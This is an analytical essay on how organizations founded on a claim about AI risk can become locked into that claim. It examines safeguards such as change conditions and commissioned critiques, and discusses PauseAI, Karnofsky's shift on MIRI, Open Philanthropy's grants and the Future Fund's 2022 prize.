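# Safeguards against thesis lock-in at organizations built on a claim about AI risk

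## What thesis lock-in is and how to tell whether a safeguard worked

A number of organizations exist because their founders took a position on how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is. The danger is that advanced AI systems could escape human control or enable someone to do catastrophic harm, with human extinction as the worst case. Some founders thought this risk was high, and others thought it was low. An organization's *thesis* is the claim about the level of AI risk on which its mission and fundraising rest. *Thesis lock-in* is a state in which an organization would keep its thesis even if the evidence turned against it, because giving it up would be too damaging.

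PauseAI is an example of an organization at high risk of lock-in. Joep Meindertsma founded it in 2023 as a Discord group, and it is now organized in more than 15 countries. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a worldwide halt to the development of the most capable AI systems "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". The group depends on donors. In the funding appeal *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, put the cost of the group's first three years at under $600,000 and expected the money to run out in October 2026. If PauseAI announced that it no longer considered AI very dangerous, it could lose its donors and volunteers at once, and its name would no longer make sense.

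A counterpart on the low-risk side of the debate is AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter and research project of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It is named for its thesis that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people can manage its dangers with largely familiar tools. Mainly readership and professional reputation depend on that claim, and these would also be painful to lose.

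### Why a thesis becomes hard to give up

An organization's thesis is hard to revise in large part because of who supports it. People donate or take a job there because they already accept the thesis, so almost nobody whose support matters has a reason to question it. Personal ties make revision harder still. da Rui and Fournes cite research from 1980 showing that social movements recruit largely through existing relationships. They also cite Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having more ties to other participants and more organizing experience, not stronger convictions. This is useful to organizers, because people who join through friends tend to follow through. It also means that a member who comes to doubt the thesis risks losing friends as well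 as a cause.

Public commitment makes a thesis even harder to abandon. Staff who have told legislators and reporters for years that the risk is high (or low) cannot retract that claim without damaging their credibility on everything else. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, says that a fund manager who loses money along with the whole market keeps the clients, while one who loses alone takes all the blame and goes broke. Da Rui and Fournes use this comparison to explain why politicians keep their worries about AI to themselves. The same thing happens inside an organization, where a lone dissenter from the house view takes all the blame for a mistake.

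*Escalation of commitment* is the tendency to put more into a course of action after it has started to fail. The classic evidence is a 1976 experiment by the organizational psychologist Barry Staw. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) describes its design in detail. Staw had 240 undergraduates make financial decisions for a fictitious company. An initial $10 million went to one of its two divisions, consumer or industrial. The students then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions as they liked.

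Staw independently varied who made the first choice and how it turned out. About half the students made the choice themselves, and the rest learned that another financial officer had made it. Some saw the chosen division recover while the other declined, and some saw the reverse. Staw measured commitment by how much of the $20 million students gave to the division that had received the first sum. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that, among students responsible for the first choice, those who got bad news gave that division 64.8% of the new money, compared with 46.0% for those who got good news. The usual explanation is self-justification, because investing more offers a chance to prove the first decision right.

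This result has not held up well. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons with 365 business students, using Staw's case materials but changing the decision to one about advertising or product design. Every participant made the first choice personally, which should have made the effect strongest. In five of the seven comparisons, people reinvested less after bad results than after good ones, and the overall averages were nearly equal, at about 54% and 55%. Armstrong and colleagues also criticized the original design because the students had too little information to work out the better investment. Either division was therefore defensible, and Staw's finding that people decided differently after bad news did not show that they decided badly.

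Later attempts also cast doubt on Staw's finding. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 people and found no escalation; participants put more money into the more promising project. Dhanda and colleagues ran a preregistered replication, publishing their plan before collecting data, and analysed 400 people. People who had made the first choice gave it more money than people who had inherited it, averaging $8.4 million against $7.0 million after bad results and $11.5 million against $9.0 million after good results. But bad results made both groups invest less, the opposite of what Staw found, and the combination of responsibility and failure had no detectable extra effect.

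The evidence still supports a moderate attachment to one's own choices, but the stronger claim that failure itself makes people double down looks doubtful. Moderate attachment is enough to make lock-in a reasonable worry, though applying results about hypothetical budgets to a founder's career is an inference that none of these experiments tested.

### Five safeguards

Organizations that take the worry seriously have a handful of devices available.

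| Safeguard | Definition | Force it counters |
|---|---|---|
| Change condition | A public statement, made beforehand, of the evidence or argument that would alter the organization's view | Public commitment: revising the view now keeps a promise |
| Registered forecast | A dated prediction, published before anyone knows the outcome and specific enough to score | Escalation: a bad result is harder to explain away |
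| Internal red team | Staff whose assignment is to find what is wrong with their own organization's reasoning | Escalation: the reviewers did not make the original choice |
| Commissioned critique | Criticism from outsiders whom the organization pays or formally invites | Selection for agreement: people who do not share the thesis get a hearing |
| Sunset clause | A rule that ends an organization or programme on a set date unless someone decides to renew it | Escalation: stopping becomes the default, and continuing needs a fresh argument |

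Researchers have fairly directly tested one of these mechanisms, handing the later decision to someone who did not make the first. Earlier studies found that removing personal responsibility reduces escalation, according to the literature summary in *vicarious entrapment*. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested the idea in a functioning organization rather than a classroom and found what they called conditional support for it. More recent evidence is more limited. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and classes its outcome as mixed.

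So there is modest evidence that red teams and outside critics help counter attachment to past choices. Neither fully solves the problem of selection, because the organization hired the red team's members and still pays them, and it usually picks the outside critics it commissions, frames their question and decides what to do with their answer.

### What counts as a change, and what caused it

Organizations fairly often announce that they have "updated" their views, which can mean three very different things. An *estimate change* revises a number or date but leaves the strategy and thesis as they were. For example, a group that expected human-level AI in 2030 now expects it in 2033. A *strategy change* alters what the organization does or funds but not its thesis. In a *thesis change*, the organization drops, reverses or greatly weakens its claim about the level of risk.

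Changes get much harder for an organization along that scale. Moving a date is easy and can even win credit for open-mindedness. A new strategy may end projects and some jobs, but donors still have their reason to give. Only a thesis change threatens the organization itself, so a long list of estimate changes is weak evidence about lock-in. PauseAI is openly flexible about strategy. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and write that PauseAI would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. That is a condition for changing strategy, and it assumes the risk is high. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has similarly said it wants to keep its organizational identity small, which makes abandoning a plan less painful.

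When a change does follow a safeguard, it remains to show that the safeguard produced it. Three questions help.

- *Did the organization state the condition before the evidence came in?* If not, anyone can construct one afterwards to fit whatever happened.
- *Does the organization credit the safeguard?* Its own account is useful, since insiders know what persuaded them, but it is weak evidence alone. Leaders like to be seen responding to criticism, and they may not know what moved them.
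- *Is there a rival explanation?* A new funder, a change of director or a surprising AI system can shift an organization's views with no help from any safeguard. Suppose a group postpones its forecast a month after commissioning a critique. If forecasters who never read the critique postponed theirs at the same time, it probably did little.

A safeguard probably caused a change when the answers are yes, yes and no. Most real cases will be less clear. For instance, a critique can speed up a change that was already under way, in which case it is partly responsible.

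### Why a change condition must work in both directions

A change condition can look rigorous but test nothing, most often because the organization names a finding that would raise its estimate of the risk and never says what follows if the finding does not appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, explained in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) that a finding is evidence for a claim only if its absence would be evidence against it. His example was the priest Friedrich Spee's 1631 description of how witch-hunters reasoned. They took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a virtuous life as proof too, because witches pretend to be good.

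Probability theory makes this exact. Write H for the claim that the catastrophe will happen and E for the finding. Then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

In words, today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates one might hold after looking at the evidence, each weighted by the chance of reaching it. The rule is standard in statistics, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* cites a 1983 paper by Goldstein for it.

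Take an organization that puts the risk at 20%. It thinks there is a 25% chance that researchers will make a certain alarming finding by the end of next year, and it says that the finding would raise its estimate to 35%. Call its estimate without the finding x:

0.20 = 0.35 × 0.25 + x × 0.75

x = (0.20 − 0.0875) / 0.75 = 0.15

If the year ends without the finding, the organization must therefore lower its estimate to 15%. If it stays at 20% instead, its average expected estimate is 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 20%, or 23.75%, so before seeing any evidence it already expects to become more worried. Either 20% was not its real estimate, or it is not treating the absence of the finding as evidence.

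The error compounds over several questions. Suppose there are four such questions, equal in evidential weight and independent of one another given whether H is true. One of the four alarming findings turns up, which is about what the organization expected. Counting all four results correctly leaves its estimate near 16%. If it counts the hit and ignores the three misses, it reaches 35%, even though every update it made was based on real evidence.

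The two changes in the estimate need not be equal in size. If the finding would be a rare and shocking event, with a 1% chance of happening, and would raise the estimate from 20% to 80%, then its absence lowers the estimate only to about 19.4%. An organization waiting for such a disaster can honestly keep almost the same estimate when none occurs. But it cannot call the finding likely in advance and then treat its absence as uninformative. The condition also needs a date, because without one the organization can always expect the finding later and never has to lower its estimate.

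The same arithmetic applies to a thesis that AI risk is low. If slow adoption of AI by businesses counts as evidence that the technology is normal, fast adoption must count against that view. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, followed this principle in 2022 when it published thresholds both above and below its own estimates.

### The case for a single demand

Some campaigners think such safeguards would do harm. PauseAI argues that some legislators agree in private that AI is dangerous but do nothing because no voters have raised it with them. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that an organized body of voters is missing, and that one cannot form around a carefully hedged set of policy options: "it needs one clear, defensible demand".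 They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A published list of findings that would make PauseAI relax its position could damage at least two of those, because supporters would argue over whether a condition had been met and industry lobbyists would quote the list as an admission of doubt.

This argument has some merit, since a placard has no room for a probability and opponents do exploit hedges. But it supports having a single *demand*, which is a matter of strategy, while a change condition concerns the thesis behind the demand. An organization can ask for one thing in public and keep a dated document on its website that sets out what would change its estimate of the risk. PauseAI's demand already includes a condition, since the halt is to last only "until" people know how to build such systems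 safely. That condition covers the possibility that researchers solve the danger, but not the possibility that the danger was smaller than PauseAI thought to begin with.

The harder problem is organizational. PauseAI gives its national chapters local autonomy but forbids them to contradict its founding documents, and the central team can revoke a chapter's right to use the name. Da Rui and Fournes have good reasons for this, since a fast-growing movement can be hijacked. Their table of failure modes has five entries: playing into the story that China will win if the West pauses, a reputation for being anti-technology, capture or drift, association with violence, and drawing money away from better work. The table doesn't include a mistaken thesis, and its warning sign for drift is chapters or messages "diverging from core values". A chapter that looked at new evidence and decided the risk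 was lower might well be flagged as drifting. The rules that protect the movement from capture would also slow down a correction, which makes it more important that the central team, at least, has committed itself to conditions under which it would reconsider.

PauseAI and other organizations with a steady thesis are not necessarily locked in, since the evidence may support what they say. As long as it does, a locked-in organization and a correct one behave alike, so an outsider can learn little from seeing that neither has changed its position. An outsider can tell more when a forecast fails or an expected finding does not arrive. An organization still open to evidence then lowers its confidence by roughly the amount its earlier numbers imply, even if it has good reason to keep the thesis.

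## Open Philanthropy and MIRI, 2012 to 2017: a published critique and a reversal

At least one organization has reversed its view of AI risk, and the person most responsible wrote down why. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, in 2007. In May 2012 he published a long case against funding the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that renamed itself MIRI the following year. Four years later he was running Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, and considered AI risk an outstanding cause. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017.

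In a 2010 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the institute was a good place to donate, and he said he was open to changing his mind in either direction.

### The 2012 critique

The institute used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It argued that an AGI would probably pursue a fixed goal, expressed as a *utility function* that scores how good each outcome is, and that humans could not stop it. It concluded that researchers had to learn in advance how to write a "Friendly" utility function, one in harmony with what people want. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky made three objections.

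One objection was that a Friendly AGI would be extremely dangerous. Karnofsky thought that if the institute built one, the chance of a catastrophic outcome would be above 90%, even after 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way.

He also accused the institute of ignoring the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool only reports it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought programmers could keep calculating an action separate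 from carrying it out even in an AGI, since nearly all existing software does so. In his view, a tool AGI would have no wants and so no reason to deceive anyone, and people could use it to work out how to build a safe agent. He argued that the institute was promoting the more dangerous design by assuming that any AGI would be an agent.

His remaining objection was that the institute's scenario was too specific, because less general AI might transform the world first and make any theory written in 2012 useless. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical.

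Karnofsky also complained that the organization lacked impressive endorsements, avoided measurable tests of its abilities, and seemed to believe without good evidence that its people were unusually rational. It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, or 22% of that year's budget. Even so, he described reducing the risk of human extinction as a fairly promising cause for philanthropy and planned to investigate it further.

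He then set out what could change his view:

- He promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies that the institute had officially authorized. After that he might change his mind, read more or stop.
- He was "unlikely to form a positive view of SI's work until and unless" he saw clear answers to his objections, or the institute changed its positions.
- He might also reconsider "if SI secures more impressive achievements and/or endorsements".
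- Clear public statements from its well-known supporters Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, endorsing its specific arguments, would shift his views "somewhat" on the question of endorsements.

These four conditions were more specific than most. A good reply could raise Karnofsky's opinion, and he warned that a poor one could lower it. But he committed only to reading the replies, and none of the conditions had a date. More importantly, they were about whether one charity deserved money, and he did not say what would change his estimate of the danger from AI.

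### What the institute conceded

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read the critique in draft. He told Karnofsky that the objections were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing. In his first public reply, he said that since September 2011 the institute had gained a strategic plan, a working donor database, monthly progress reports and three or four people checking its bank accounts. He said much of this came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and blamed the delay on "a gap in general rationality" more than on a lack of money.

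The admission was candid, but Karnofsky's critique did not start the reforms, which had begun eight months before he published it. In a fuller reply in July 2012, Muehlhauser also conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague and that it had not tried very hard to win endorsements.

The institute did not change its position on the danger itself. In June, Yudkowsky responded to the tool argument by writing that a program that only displays plans still needs a rule for choosing what to display, and that this rule could go wrong. For instance, a program that aims to leave users with accurate predictions might pick a report that makes its own prediction come true. Designing a safe tool would therefore take much the same expertise as designing a safe agent. He added that most of the field's leading figures had not seen tool AI as the obvious solution either, so it was hardly negligent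 of the institute not to discuss it.

Karnofsky thanked both men and answered them in the comments. He still thought the institute's approach was the more dangerous one, and he found its achievements insufficient. He had offered to read authorized replies, but that process ended within months without changing his recommendation.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky shifted from sceptic to advocate between 2013 and 2015. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes the shift, and his companion document for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, discusses its causes at length.

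In 2012 he had assumed that any topic this important must have a community of real experts. Few people with relevant credentials endorsed MIRI, so he inferred that the experts knew of strong counterarguments and were not bothering to state them. His best guess at those counterarguments was the difference between tools and agents. His view therefore depended on whether AI researchers had good reasons for ignoring the problem, which he had not listed among his conditions.

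After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in AI, and they gave him the first indication that experts had no concrete reasons to dismiss MIRI's concerns. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the concerns or afraid of looking unserious. GiveWell's researchers began a brief investigation in January 2014, and by June he guessed that the experts' inaction did not reflect justified confidence.

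Karnofsky described the reception of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, as his most dramatic update. He had skimmed the book before its release and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though more clearly and carefully put. He says he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving a powerful AI goals that match human values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing and saw no AI researcher use his tool argument. Reports from a safety conference organized by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

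*Progress in AI* weakened the tool argument more directly. Excitement was growing about deep learning, which trains large networks on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. With reinforcement learning, an agent might be quicker and easier to build than a tool. Both methods also made it very hard to see how a system reached its conclusions, whereas Karnofsky had counted on a tool being transparent. He had acknowledged these possibilities before but thought them unlikely.

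New arguments did surprisingly little to change Karnofsky's mind, since Bostrom's case resembled one he had already rejected. He mainly learned how other people responded to Bostrom's case. He also credits his growing respect for the effective altruism community, which tries to do as much good as possible and had introduced him to the issue. He shared a house with one of its members, Nick Beckstead, and considers his changing social circle a real but minor cause. Improvements in how MIRI ran itself also helped.

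Karnofsky's failed prediction about Bostrom's book worked much as a registered forecast should, because the surprise exposed a bad assumption. But he reported the prediction two years afterwards, from memory. If he had published it before the book came out, outsiders could have checked how confident he was and how much the result should have changed his mind.

### Whether his 2012 conditions mattered

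| Condition in 2012 | What happened | Role in Karnofsky's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized replies from the institute | Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky replied within two months | He does not list them as a cause |
| Statements from Thiel and Kurzweil | He mentions none | None |
| More impressive endorsements | Russell and several public figures took the problem seriously | Large, though they backed the idea and not the institute |
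| More impressive achievements | MIRI improved its operations | Small |
| Clear answers to his objections | Developments in AI made tools look harder to build | Moderate, though the answer did not come from the institute |

Karnofsky's published list of conditions probably did not cause the reversal. Endorsements came closest to a condition that worked, since he had said beforehand that they mattered to him and expert opinion did move him. But he had asked for endorsements of the charity, and the experts who moved him were endorsing the importance of the problem. When he explained the reversal, he did not credit the list and gave several other possible causes.

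Publishing the critique may still have helped. Because Karnofsky had committed himself in writing to the tool argument, he had a specific argument to look for when AI researchers began to criticize Bostrom, and he noticed that none of them made it. A better condition would have addressed the crux by committing him to treat the risk as real if AI researchers engaged with these arguments and produced no strong rebuttal. He could have written that in 2012, and anyone could then have asked him in 2015 whether the condition had been met.

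### The 2016 review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy accepted that the risk was real, but it still put considerable effort into deciding whether MIRI deserved money. Its account of the 2016 grant describes a review of five recent results that MIRI considered among its best. They came from MIRI's *Agent Foundations* agenda, which studied mathematically how a highly reliable reasoning system should work. Four were about *logical uncertainty*, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to statements whose truth is too hard to compute. For example, nobody knows the 10^100th digit of pi, so a reasonable person would give each possible digit a chance of about one in ten, but under ordinary probability theory the right digit already has probability 1.

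Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Four of its technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, also took part, with two reading each of the four papers. The fifth result, logical induction, got no outside review because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

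The forms in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) show that the two groups answered different questions. The outsiders judged whether a paper was new, sound and clear, what it contributed to the theory of good reasoning, and how long someone else would take to produce similar results. Only the internal advisers judged whether the work dealt with a real obstacle to safe AI and how it compared with other safety research. Open Philanthropy therefore commissioned a critique without inviting the outsiders to question the claim that AI is dangerous.

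Their opinions of the papers varied:

- *A method for letting a proof-checking program reason about its own proofs.* The outside reviewer called it an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One internal adviser rated it about as promising as other safety research, and another rated it less promising than usual.
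- *A way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.* Neither outside reviewer was much impressed. One complained that the method was hopelessly slow and that the researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities", though he liked the general area.
- *A method for making predictions when feedback arrives very late.* One outsider found gaps in the proofs, and another thought the paper added very little to existing knowledge.

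Open Philanthropy called MIRI's research nontrivial but unimpressive. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

Before the reviews, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked time for a long exchange. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2016), agreed with much of the criticism. He wrote that neither of the two weaker papers was very compelling on its own, and that they mattered because the effort to combine them had led to logical induction. MIRI's prediction was correct, and it deserves credit for recording it. But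 the prediction also meant that unfavorable reviews would be only weak evidence against MIRI.

Open Philanthropy turned down a larger grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It still granted $500,000, for several reasons. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about such problems the longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. MIRI had been writing about value alignment since at least 2001, when almost nobody else was, and Open Philanthropy wanted to recognize that. A grant might also draw more researchers into the field, and it would compensate MIRI's staff for the time spent on the review.

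Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year but planned a fuller reassessment after two. To continue funding MIRI after that, it would probably need a stronger case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or "new positive impact along some other dimension". This was a better statement of what would change the funder's mind than Karnofsky's in 2012, because it set a date and made stopping the default. But the last criterion was broad enough to allow renewal for almost any reason.

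### One favourable review and $3.75 million

The reassessment came early, in October 2017, when Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. This was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier amount. MIRI's announcement, *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), called the grant by far the largest contribution MIRI had ever received.

The main new evidence was a single, very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) describes the reviewer as a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It also worried less that a big grant would look like a special endorsement, because it had since funded several other AI safety projects.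 On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it had become more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

Giving so much weight to one good review after several poor ones may look like favouritism, but it can be reasonable. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that the research is very valuable. It expects a leading researcher to be enthusiastic with probability 10% if the work is valuable and 2% if it is not. These numbers are invented, but they show how differently the two kinds of review should count:

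After a lukewarm review: (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.28

After an enthusiastic review: (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.02) = 0.68

A lukewarm review barely lowers the estimate, while an enthusiastic one more than doubles it. This is a problem if a funder keeps asking until somebody is enthusiastic. If nine other researchers had independently given lukewarm reviews of the same work, the estimate should fall from 68% to about 50%. The outside reviewers in 2016 had read different papers, which MIRI considered less important, so their verdicts should count less heavily against logical induction. Even so, a funder that relies on one favourable review should report how many people it asked.

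This review is the factor in the case most likely to have caused a change. Open Philanthropy had said beforehand that a stronger case for the research would matter. After receiving one, it named the review as a reason for the increase, alongside its lower concern about signalling. But it changed only what it funded, so this was a strategy change. Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years in 2019, while seeing the basic pros and cons much as before, and another $7.7 million in 2020. Its general support from 2016 to 2020 came to about $14.6 million.

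### Would a reversal toward lower risk be as easy?

Karnofsky's change of mind was large, but GiveWell had no thesis about AI to give up. In 2012 it was known for its work on international aid, and no donor supported it out of a belief that AI was safe. When Karnofsky decided that the risk deserved substantial funding, he had to admit a mistake, but no programme had to close and nobody had to find another job. The change even brought benefits, since the effective altruism community had become a source of donors, job candidates and colleagues. The case therefore shows that a careful sceptic can become alarmed when the organization has little to lose, but not that an organization would give up a view it depends on.

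A reversal in the other direction would have been much harder by the end of 2017. Open Philanthropy had a programme officer for AI risk and a growing list of grantees, and it aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. It usually avoided giving a group more than half, partly to protect the group's independence, but losing that much income would still have badly hurt MIRI. Many of the people whose judgement Karnofsky now trusted most also shared his concern about AI risk. Open Philanthropy could still have survived giving up on AI risk, because it also funded work on farm animals and pandemics. MIRI could not easily have done the same, and although it later abandoned much of its research, it kept its thesis.

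Karnofsky's standards of evidence had also changed. In 2012 he took the experts' silence as a sign that MIRI was probably wrong. By 2016 he was less inclined to treat a lack of expert support as evidence against an argument, and he gave more weight to ideas that were popular among effective altruists. He had good reason, because he had just found that the experts had no unstated rebuttal. But the change removed one of the signals that could have made him less worried about AI risk. Expert indifference could even make the cause more attractive, because Open Philanthropy looked for neglected problems. Conversely, he wondered in 2015 whether the growing interest in AI risk meant that the field no longer needed his money.

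A detailed rebuttal from experts could still have changed his view, since he wrote that surprising arguments deserve attention "until and unless flaws are uncovered". He also admitted that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind. But he did not say in his public summary of the reversal what kind of flaw, or how many uneventful years, would lead Open Philanthropy to shrink its AI programme. Open Philanthropy did not formally invite outsiders to argue for a lower estimate until its essay contest in 2023, when it had far more invested in the answer.

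## Prizes for changing a funder's mind: the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy

The idea for that contest came from another funder. On 23 September 2022 the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone whose arguments moved its estimates of AI risk far enough. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, announced the prize. He thought it "really possible" that AI was "a misguided sideshow", that the fund should focus on it even more, or that it was working on the wrong parts of the problem. He wanted to find out quickly because the answer could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

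### Three numbers and the price of moving them

The fund published three probabilities, each with thresholds at which it would pay.

| Proposition | Stated probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
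| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

AGI here meant roughly a computer program that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The fund would pay $500,000 for a published analysis that moved one of the probabilities to a threshold, and $1.5 million for one that moved either of the first two below 3% or above 75%. It also offered $200,000 for a critique good enough to become the standard one, even if it didn't cross a threshold. Beckstead gave Karnofsky's 2012 post as an example of past work that might have qualified for this prize. At least six entrants would each receive $15,000 or more.

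According to a footnote, the figures were Beckstead's own and did not necessarily represent the views of his team or its funders. One commenter found it strange to spend so much on changing one person's views. The objection has some merit, because an entrant could have won $1.5 million by lowering Beckstead's estimate to 3% while his colleagues stayed at 15% and kept making the same grants.

Beckstead also wrote that entrants could reasonably doubt whether a team that had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit that the spending was a mistake. The fund therefore planned a second panel, made up of *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting near-term events. Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, would choose them, and they would independently read some of the most popular or most often nominated entries. If they thought an entry deserved a top prize that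 the fund had refused it, the fund would pay at least $200,000, to no more than one entrant per proposition. They could also recommend extra awards among the smaller prizes.

The panel of superforecasters made it safer for a sceptic to spend weeks on an essay. But the fund did not promise to adopt their probabilities or to change its grants if they disagreed with it, so it could have paid the $200,000 and carried on as before.

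The offer included numbers, thresholds on both sides and a deadline of 23 December, so it was much more precise than Karnofsky's 2012 conditions. But a change condition should say what evidence would change the estimate, and the offer did not. Beckstead's answer to the question of what could substantially alter the fund's views began "We don't know." He then said he liked arguments with clearly stated premises and explicit probabilities. He also said that a group of technical experts could be "pretty persuasive" if they reached quite different conclusions and explained the errors in the best existing arguments.

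One potential entrant complained that they didn't know the fund's cruxes and so didn't know what to write about. The reply pointed to a report by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, which breaks the risk into a chain of premises and gives each a probability. Beckstead found those probabilities reasonable, though he thought the final figure was somewhat low. He said he would probably update his view if someone convinced him that the probabilities should be much higher or lower.

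### How strong the evidence had to be

The thresholds look far from the starting points, but percentages are a poor guide to how much evidence a change requires. It is easier to work in odds. A probability of 15% means odds of 15 to 85, or 0.176. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 15% means odds of 15 to 85, or 0.176, and 7% means odds of 7 to 93, or 0.075. Moving from 15% to 7% therefore takes evidence that favours "no catastrophe" by 0.176 / 0.075, or about 2.3 to 1. The last column below shows how accurate a yes-or-no test would have to be to justify each change. A test that is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, gives a ratio of 70 to 30, also about 2.3 to 1.

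| Change in the estimate | Prize | Evidence needed | Accuracy of an equivalent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 15% to 7% | $500,000 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| Catastrophe, 15% to 35% | $500,000 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Catastrophe, 15% to 3% | $1.5 million | 5.7 to 1 | 85% |
| Catastrophe, 15% to 75% | $1.5 million | 17 to 1 | 94% |
| AGI by 2043, 20% to 10% | $500,000 | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| AGI by 2043, 20% to 45% | $500,000 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
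| AGI by 2043, 20% to 3% | $1.5 million | 8.1 to 1 | 89% |
| AGI by 2043, 20% to 75% | $1.5 million | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| AGI by 2100, 60% to 30% | $500,000 | 3.5 to 1 | 78% |

So the fund set a fairly low bar for its $500,000 awards, asking for a good reason to doubt its figure rather than proof that it was wrong. But the reason had to be new to Beckstead, because an objection he had already taken into account would not change his estimate, however sound it was. He had already read Carlsmith's report and several reviews of it, and he said that none of the reviews would have won a large prize.

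Sceptics also needed weaker evidence to win the same $1.5 million. Persuading Beckstead that catastrophe was very unlikely took evidence of 5.7 to 1, while persuading him that it was very likely took 17 to 1. A similar conclusion follows from the rule that an estimate must equal the average of the estimates one expects to hold later. Suppose that 15% was an honest figure and that new arguments moved it in small steps until it reached either 7% or 35%. The probability that it would reach 7% first is 5/7, or about 71%, because 5/7 × 7% + 2/7 × 35% = 15%. If Beckstead trusted his own number, he should have expected to pay for reassuring arguments more often than for alarming ones.

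Commenters found other problems with the thresholds. Two essays might together move an estimate past a threshold that neither reached alone, and the order in which the judges read them could decide who got paid. Entrants also had a reason to leave out evidence against their own argument. One commenter proposed paying for every shift in proportion to its size. Another replied that small shifts seldom alter a funder's decision, so moving an estimate a tenth of the way to a threshold might be worth about a hundredth as much as reaching it.

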